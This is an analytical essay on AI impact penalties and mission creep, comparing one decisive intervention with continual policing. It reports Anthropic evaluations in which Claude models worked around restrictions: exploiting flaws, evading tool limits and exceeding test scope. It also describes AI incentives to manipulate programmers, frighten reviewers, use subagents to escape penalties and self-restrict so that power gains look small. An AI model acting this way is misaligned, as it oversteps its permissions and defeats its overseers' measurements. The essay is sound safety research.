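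An impact penalty cannot favor one intervention or many until designers decide what counts as one intervention. Some technical work tries to make that decision matter less. In a later update to *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner tentatively reports a new version of the long-term penalty that seems to give the same total however designers divide up the AI's actions. That would remove one source of arbitrary results, but it would not settle whether the actions of a system the AI launches count as the AI's own.

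Another option mentioned in Vika's post is to calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing the AI's whole course of behavior with doing nothing, so that the entire mission counts as one action. This requires a model good enough to predict the whole mission, and the AI would also need some reason to stick to the plan afterwards. Dividing the mission into steps does not guarantee that the AI will stick to its plan either. In a comment under the post, Armstrong argues that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time, meaning that an AI may no longer favor its original plan once it has begun to carry it out.

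A protector and anything it builds would have to count as one agent, for the same reason that Alice and Bob do. It is less clear who else belongs to the group. A successor that keeps watch surely does, but a person with a shutdown switch makes their own decisions, and a government that copies the system has only followed an example. Including them all would bring back the incentive to control other people, while leaving them out would reward the AI for delegating.

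Arbital's backup AI example shows a similar difficulty in choosing the period the AI considers. If the AI considers only its present round of work, it can build a backup without counting what the backup will let it do later. If it also considers later rounds, it has a reason to use the present round to prepare to look harmless in the next. For example, it might steady the weather or influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

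If designers nonetheless count every change once, over the whole time the danger lasts, and include whatever the AI launches, the penalty for a hundred periods of policing in the running example falls from 5,100 to 150. The penalty for launching a system to do the same work is still 155, so the AI no longer gains by handing over the job. The penalty for disabling the factories is 110, which is once again lower than the penalty for policing only if the policing would last longer than 60 periods.

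## How the choice changes the risk of mission creep

The running example fixes the size of the watch in advance, at 100 periods with one unit of change in each. In practice, a mandate can grow after the AI has started work. Its purpose grows if an AI meant to stop catastrophic AI also begins to stop ordinary computer crime. Its means grow if the AI goes from blocking chip orders to breaking into laboratories, and its duration grows if a two-year watch is still running in its tenth year.

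Continual policing generally seems more likely than one decisive intervention to widen an AI's mandate, because it gives the AI's purpose and powers more time to grow. But a single intervention can be too broad from the start, and some impact penalties themselves give an AI reasons to take on more. Nobody appears to have measured any of this in an agent with an impact penalty. The argument relies on incentives that researchers have found in small examples and on what has happened to human mandates.

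### An order that covers too much

An AI that disables the chip factories and then switches off can't decide later to inspect universities as well. But the people who write its order have to choose the scope beforehand, and if they expect only one chance, they have a reason to make it broad. An order to "disable every machine that could run a dangerous system" might cover a few hundred data centers when they write it, but millions of ordinary computers if better algorithms arrive before the AI acts. A monitoring program that expanded that far over ten years would overreach just as much, but people would have time to object as it grew.

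An impact penalty discourages this only if it is strict enough. Suppose the act in the running example changes the world by 60 units and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while a broader version changes it by 70 units and succeeds 95 percent of the time. With an impact budget of 100 units, the narrow version scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the broad one scores 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25, so the AI prefers the narrow version. With a budget of 400, the scores are 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 and 0.95 − 0.175 = 0.775, so it prefers the broad one. Designers who loosen the penalty so that the AI acts at all may also remove its reason to act narrowly.

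Whatever broke into the factories' control systems also still exists after the act, and its owners now know that it works. If the effect wears off and they have to act again, the second round will probably be larger than the first. Rivals who have lost the newest factories may turn to older chips, so the next order would then cover older factories, and the one after that might cover secondhand machines.

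If a decisive intervention is hard to reverse, the effects of an overly broad order will also be hard to undo. Operators could choose a reversible method, such as locking the factories' machines instead of wrecking them, but someone would then have to control the locks and decide whose factory may reopen. That ongoing role can expand beyond its original purpose.

### A watch with no obvious end

Policing has no natural stopping point. A year without a catastrophe could mean that the policing worked or that the danger has gone, and the record looks the same either way. A near miss looks like a reason to do more. Unless somebody sets a time limit in advance, as Goertzel did with his Nanny's planned handover, the people in charge may never see evidence that they should stop.

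The means of monitoring tend to grow because the people being monitored adapt. If the AI inspects large data centers, a secret project can spread its work over many small ones, and the AI then needs access to those. The purpose can also grow because the equipment has other uses. A system that can find a hidden training run could probably also find tax fraud, and a government will eventually ask for it to be used that way.

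A decisive intervention avoids most of the risk of mission creep if it leaves no system behind. If it installs a permanent monitoring system, that system's role can expand as much as any other's.

### Ten extensions of 5 percent

With a stepwise inaction baseline, each extension of a watch becomes part of the starting point for the next, much as the household robot's open door did. Having the AI predict delayed effects wouldn't fix this if an extension's consequences depend on later extensions nobody has decided on yet.

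In an invented example, a mandate starts with a size of 100, and the AI's operators let it grow by 5 percent ten times. The final size is

100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

After ten extensions of 5 percent each, the mandate has grown by 63 percent. Fifteen extensions would more than double it, and fifty would make it over eleven times as large. The table compares ten extensions with a single jump to the same size, assuming each unit of mandate changes the world by one unit.

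| Rule | Ten extensions | One jump |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids growth of more than 5 percent in a step | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Adds each step's percentage growth | 50 | 63 |
| Adds the squares of the increases | About 403 | About 3,955 |
| Adds the increases | 63 | 63 |
| Charges in each of ten periods for the distance from the original size | About 321 | About 629 |

A limit on each step does not stop the gradual growth, and squaring the increases gives it about a tenth of the jump's penalty. Adding the increases without squaring them counts the full 63. But with a stepwise baseline that counts each change once, the AI incurs no further penalty for keeping the larger mandate, however long the watch lasts.

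The last row uses a fixed inaction baseline. The ten extensions still incur a smaller total penalty than the jump, because the mandate is smaller in the early periods. After that, the larger mandate adds 63 to the penalty in every period, so the AI has a continuing reason to shrink it. The fixed baseline is clearly better for this purpose, but it gives the AI other reasons to expand its work.

### Holding the world still

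With a fixed baseline, the real world tends to move further from the baseline as the consequences of each intervention spread. The AI can lower its penalty by holding everything else on its original course, which gives it the incentive for stasis behind Arbital's weather-control system.

In another of Arbital's examples, an AI that has received its task edits its programmers so that they act as they would have if it had taken the null action. In the extreme case, the impact measure might be lowest when all matter is frozen in place.

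An AI on watch would have a great deal to hold still. Each laboratory it blocks lays off researchers, who take other jobs and start other companies. Even if the designers exempt the averted catastrophe from the penalty, the AI has a reason to manage these people's careers so that the economy looks as it would have looked without the interference. Its purpose has then grown from preventing one disaster to managing everything that its own presence changes. A penalty meant to keep the AI's role small would have caused the growth. (Arbital does not discuss a watch, but the incentive is the same.)

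A decisive intervention also disturbs the world, and an AI with a fixed baseline might try to reverse the disturbance. Operators can prevent this by switching the AI off as soon as the factories are down, but that option isn't available during an ongoing watch, which requires the AI to stay on.

Arbital also describes the opposite failure, in which the AI stops trying to keep things unchanged because it has already disturbed them as much as possible. If almost anything the AI does will change the weather, it might as well change it usefully, since a deliberate hurricane is penalized no more than an accidental one. The same could happen with markets or elections after years of interference in the chip trade. Once the AI has made their outcomes unpredictable, the penalty might no longer discourage it from choosing those outcomes.

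Counting only the effects the AI can foresee would distinguish a hurricane it causes deliberately from one it causes by accident. Arbital raises the concern that this would also let an AI release poisons as long as it did not know who would be hurt.

The risk of mission creep also grows as the AI learns more about the world. In training, it may treat most things as unconnected, so that most actions affect only a few of them. If it later learns that everything it does affects everything else a little, the same penalty can produce quite different behavior. A single intervention may be over before this happens, but an AI that keeps learning while it intervenes for several decades has plenty of time to make this discovery.

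Arbital describes one proposed penalty, a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes, making the penalty enormous. An AI with that penalty would spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. Its monitoring would never end, because there would always be another improbable disaster to make less probable. According to Arbital, avoiding this requires that the size of a possible penalty not grow faster than its probability shrinks.

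### An AI that ties its own hands

AUP measures what the AI could achieve, so the AI can lower its penalty by changing what it could achieve. Armstrong found that this makes agents inconsistent over time, in that they will give up some reward now to limit their later choices.

His example is a robot on a grid that earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty measures changes in how easily the robot could reach a red one. The direct route to the blue button is eight squares long and passes within three squares of the red button, so it incurs a penalty. Another route stays at least seven squares from the red button but is 46 squares long, so the reward comes much later.

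Armstrong then lets the robot block itself from moving south for a number of turns, which incurs one small penalty. While the block lasts, the robot cannot reach the red button from anywhere along the direct route, so walking past the button no longer changes how soon the robot could reach it. The robot takes the direct route and incurs no further penalty.

The robot would not have gone south anyway, so the block only changes the comparison used to calculate the penalty.

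An AI on watch could use the same trick to hide growth in its means. Suppose all the goals in its penalty involve sending money, and it locks its own payment system for a month. Breaking into a laboratory's network during that month might barely change how well it could pursue those goals. The lock would then keep the break-in's measured impact small, even though the AI had gained real power over laboratories.

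Stuart Armstrong (2020) shows in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* that the fixed inaction baseline also produces time inconsistency, so the stepwise baseline's fresh start at every step is not the cause. The inconsistency arises because measures like AUP depend on what the agent could do if it chose its later actions as well as possible. If the penalty depends only on the current and previous states, it is an ordinary reward, and the agent has no incentive to restrict itself.

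Armstrong points out that even that result depends on wording. Instead of removing "go south" from its list of possible actions, the robot could put itself in a state where going south has the same effect as standing still. Its list of actions has not formally changed, so the robot counts as consistent, but in practice it has restricted itself just as before.

A reader replied that the outcome depends on who calculates the penalty. An outside party could ignore the robot's restrictions and calculate the penalty as though the robot could still move in any direction. Limiting itself helps the robot only if the outside party accepts that it has done so. But if the outside party accepts such assurances, the robot could promise always to choose the course with the smallest penalty, and the penalty would disappear.

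When an AI keeps watch, this is a good reason for someone else to measure its mandate, based on the powers it holds rather than those it says it will use. A decisive intervention offers less scope for the trick because there are fewer later penalties to avoid. An AI could still limit itself just before acting, so designers would need the outside measurement in both cases.

### Drift without a culprit

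In listing reasons for pessimism about impact measures, Turner has quoted Paul Christiano, who thinks the world is more likely to go wrong over months or years than all at once. If this ends in catastrophe, Christiano expects it to happen because people had very little idea what was going on and felt unable to step back, since they did not trust everyone else to give them the time. He does not expect the cause to be an AI that was asked for a small impact and found a loophole that allowed a large one.

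He says expecting people to stop such a gradual failure is like expecting wars and slow environmental disasters never to happen. People often see both coming and still fail to prevent them.

A penalty on each step could miss mission creep because people may have requested the steps that lead to it. If a government asks the AI to check research papers as well as chip orders, checking papers is part of the task, so designers would want to exempt its effects from the penalty. A running total for a single AI would also miss drift to which several companies' AIs had each contributed a little.

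People can lose control without any AI gaining abilities. If a country's human inspectors retire and nobody replaces them, the monitoring AI has the same abilities as before, but people can no longer check its work or take over from it.

Researchers disagree about whether an impact measure needs to register such a change. In the comments under Vika's post, Turner distinguishes between using these measures to stop catastrophic power-seeking and using them to prevent side effects such as running over cats. He focuses on power-seeking and thinks it should be enough to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself. Koen Holtman replies that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more parties with different goals share an environment, so he wants models that include at least two players and compare their power.

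Holtman seems right about long watches. The retired inspectors would show up in a comparison between people and the AI, but probably not in a measure of the AI alone. He adds that people may need such comparisons to study the problem, even if the AI's own score does not include them. A decisive intervention creates less dependence on the AI, provided the AI does not stay on to do work that people used to do.

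### What happened to human mandates

The term "mission creep" comes from the American intervention in Somalia. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush said the operation had a "limited objective", which Military.com (2025) identifies as protecting aid deliveries. The columnist Jim Hoagland used the new phrase in *The Washington Post* in April 1993. The U.S. Naval Institute's 1994 review of the Marine Corps reports that many senior Marines used it to describe their main fear, after a year in which the chief activity had changed "from feeding to fighting".

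The intervention in Somalia doesn't exactly fit either model, decisive intervention or continual policing. The American-led force that secured the aid did roughly what it had come to do and handed over to the United Nations after five months. The handover depended more on Washington's political timetable than on progress on the ground, and American troops left before the UN had filled its posts. The UN force had a much more ambitious mandate to enforce order, which set local warlords against it. That summer, American combat troops returned to help pursue militia leaders.

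The first mission stopped on time, but the mandate still grew because the danger had not ended. It grew through a few formal decisions rather than many small ones. Similarly, if an AI performs one act and leaves without ending the danger, whoever takes over may need stronger means and have less time to prepare.

Other people's expectations can also expand a mandate. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, many Somalis expected the Americans to stay for a long time and rebuild the country. People might expect the same of an AI that had just saved them from a catastrophe.

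The comparison is weaker on how mission creep ends. The deaths of American soldiers turned the public at home against the mission, and the troops withdrew. An AI that polices laboratories with software would lose nobody, so a failing effort could continue for much longer before anyone saw a reason to end it.

Technical systems are a closer comparison. Scholars of surveillance call it "function creep" when a technology spreads beyond its original purposes. The European Union, for example, built a fingerprint database to decide which country should handle a person's asylum claim, and later let police search it for suspects in serious crimes.

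Koops (2021) notes in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year use the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system properly does. He says that calling a change function creep draws attention to how something that looks like more of the same has become different in kind.

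Any measure that only counts amounts can miss a change in the kind of thing an AI does. Suppose an AI that inspects 1,000 chip orders a month also starts reading the private messages of ten researchers. The number of things it inspects has grown by 1 percent, but it now monitors people as well as goods. Koops's analysis applies well to the choice of what to measure, but it is a conceptual study and gives no estimate of how often such changes happen.

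An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the social effects of AI, argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems rather than an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. If so, the risk depends more on what equipment exists than on the mandate's wording, which favors an act that leaves no equipment behind. Continual monitoring cannot meet that condition, and neither can a single act that works by installing a monitoring system.

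Emergency powers can last for decades through repeated renewal. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. It gave the law six months, but successive parliaments renewed or replaced it for a quarter of a century, until a permanent law took over. In the United States, the national emergency that President Carter declared during the 1979 Iran hostage crisis ends each year unless the president renews it. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since then has renewed it.

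But some emergency powers do end on schedule, as most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 did after two years. The few well-known cases of powers that lasted show that a power granted for a short term can last for decades if it is easy to renew. We can't infer from them how often emergency powers outlast their cause, because people remember the ones that lasted.

How far this applies to an AI depends on who decides whether to renew the watch. The same kinds of officials would probably decide, and they would also fear being blamed if they ended the watch and something went wrong. With a catastrophic AI, that fear would be stronger and more reasonable.

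### Agents that go past their task

Current AI agents sometimes expand what they can do without being told to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from tests and from the company's own use of Claude. When Claude met a restriction, it often worked around it instead of stopping. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

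Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the form was an invented tip to a police department. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. Rijo notes that the company did not publish how many cases there were or in what share of runs they occurred, so they show that such behavior happens but not how common it is.

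Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and turned off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

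At least in the earlier incidents that Anthropic analyzed in September, the models chose the wrong means but kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, although in some cases they tried to stop the task. When the researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

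This evidence doesn't test an impact penalty, because Anthropic does not describe the models as having one. But it does suggest that limiting an AI's purpose won't by itself limit its means. An AI that only ever wanted to prevent a catastrophe might still break into places its operators had told it to stay out of.

The risk of mission creep grows with the number of tasks. If an AI exceeds its permission in one task out of 200, it has a 39 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent tasks. A decisive intervention that consisted of a single task would carry a risk of 0.5 percent, though the AI could do far more damage if it exceeded its permission in that task. If the intervention needed a hundred separate break-ins, it would lose this advantage.

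Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring tools work reliably. This removes the access, whereas an impact penalty only discourages its use. Evaluations can run without the internet for a while, but an AI policing the world's laboratories would need it continuously.

### Expiry dates

With an expiry date, the watch ends unless somebody renews it, rather than continuing until somebody ends it. The British and American examples suggest that this can make little difference if renewal becomes a habit.

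Suppose that each year reviewers have a 95 percent chance of renewing a watch, whether or not the danger remains. A watch that is no longer needed then has about an even chance of surviving 13 reviews. If the danger lasts for 20 years, there is a 64 percent chance that reviewers will let the watch lapse at one of the first 20 reviews. An expiry date therefore helps only if reviewers can tell whether the danger has passed, and they can't tell that from a quiet year.

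The AI's score should also depend only on whether anyone builds a catastrophic AI before its term expires, so that the AI gains nothing from a renewal. If later events counted too, the AI would have a reason to frighten the reviewers into extending its term. But an AI scored only on events during its term has no reason to help people prepare for the day it stops, so they would have to make that a separate task.

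### An account kept across periods

A cumulative account is the most direct answer to the shifting baseline because it compares the present mandate with the original one, regardless of how many steps came between them. With a limit of 20 percent on total growth, the operators in the earlier example could approve three extensions of 5 percent, which would bring the mandate from 100 to about 116. A fourth would bring it to about 122, so the limit would block it.

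If the account records only the net size of the mandate, the AI could swap 20 chip inspections for 20 searches of private homes without changing the total. If it instead adds up every change, including reductions, as AUP's sum does, the AI has a reason to keep powers it no longer needs. Separate accounts for purposes, means and duration would prevent that swap. Operators could then subtract a power that the AI gives up without making room for a power of a different kind.

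Some growth is justified. If researchers discover a way to build dangerous systems on ordinary laptops, monitoring only data centers becomes useless. An account of the total growth since the beginning can't show whether an extension is necessary, but it can help ensure that people decide openly and with that total in view.

If people, rather than the AI, keep the account and the AI plans only for its present task, it has less to gain from preparations like the weather-control system. Having people keep the account also avoids some of the problems that arise when an AI limits its own ability to act, as long as they record the access the AI actually has.

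The account matters for a decisive intervention mostly if people repeat it. It would then show, for example, that the third intervention covers three times as many factories as the first. It cannot correct an original order that was too broad, because it uses that order as its starting point.

### Shutdown after each task

Switching the AI off after every task best suits a decisive intervention, which is a single task. Operators could also divide ongoing monitoring into monthly tasks and start each month with a fresh copy of the AI, without the old passwords or plans. The AI would then have little chance to accumulate resources, and people would have to decide its purpose every month.

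The mandate could still grow between tasks. If each month's order is 5 percent larger than the last, ten such increases produce the same 63 percent growth, and here the operators are responsible for all of it. Shutdown also leaves gaps in monitoring, which could be fatal if the danger is constant. Overlapping the copies would close the gaps, but then the AI as a whole would never be off.

Shutting down the AI does not stop anything it has built. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong argues that under the stepwise baseline, a subagent (an agent the AI creates) completely undermines every impact measure. He finds that a fixed inaction baseline holds up better if the measure is defined in terms of the world, without reference to the AI. A subagent's effects then count just as the AI's own would, so creating one makes no difference.

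Operators who rely on shutdown would therefore benefit from keeping that kind of measure running after the AI is off. If the world keeps moving away from the baseline faster than they expected, something the AI left behind may still be having effects.
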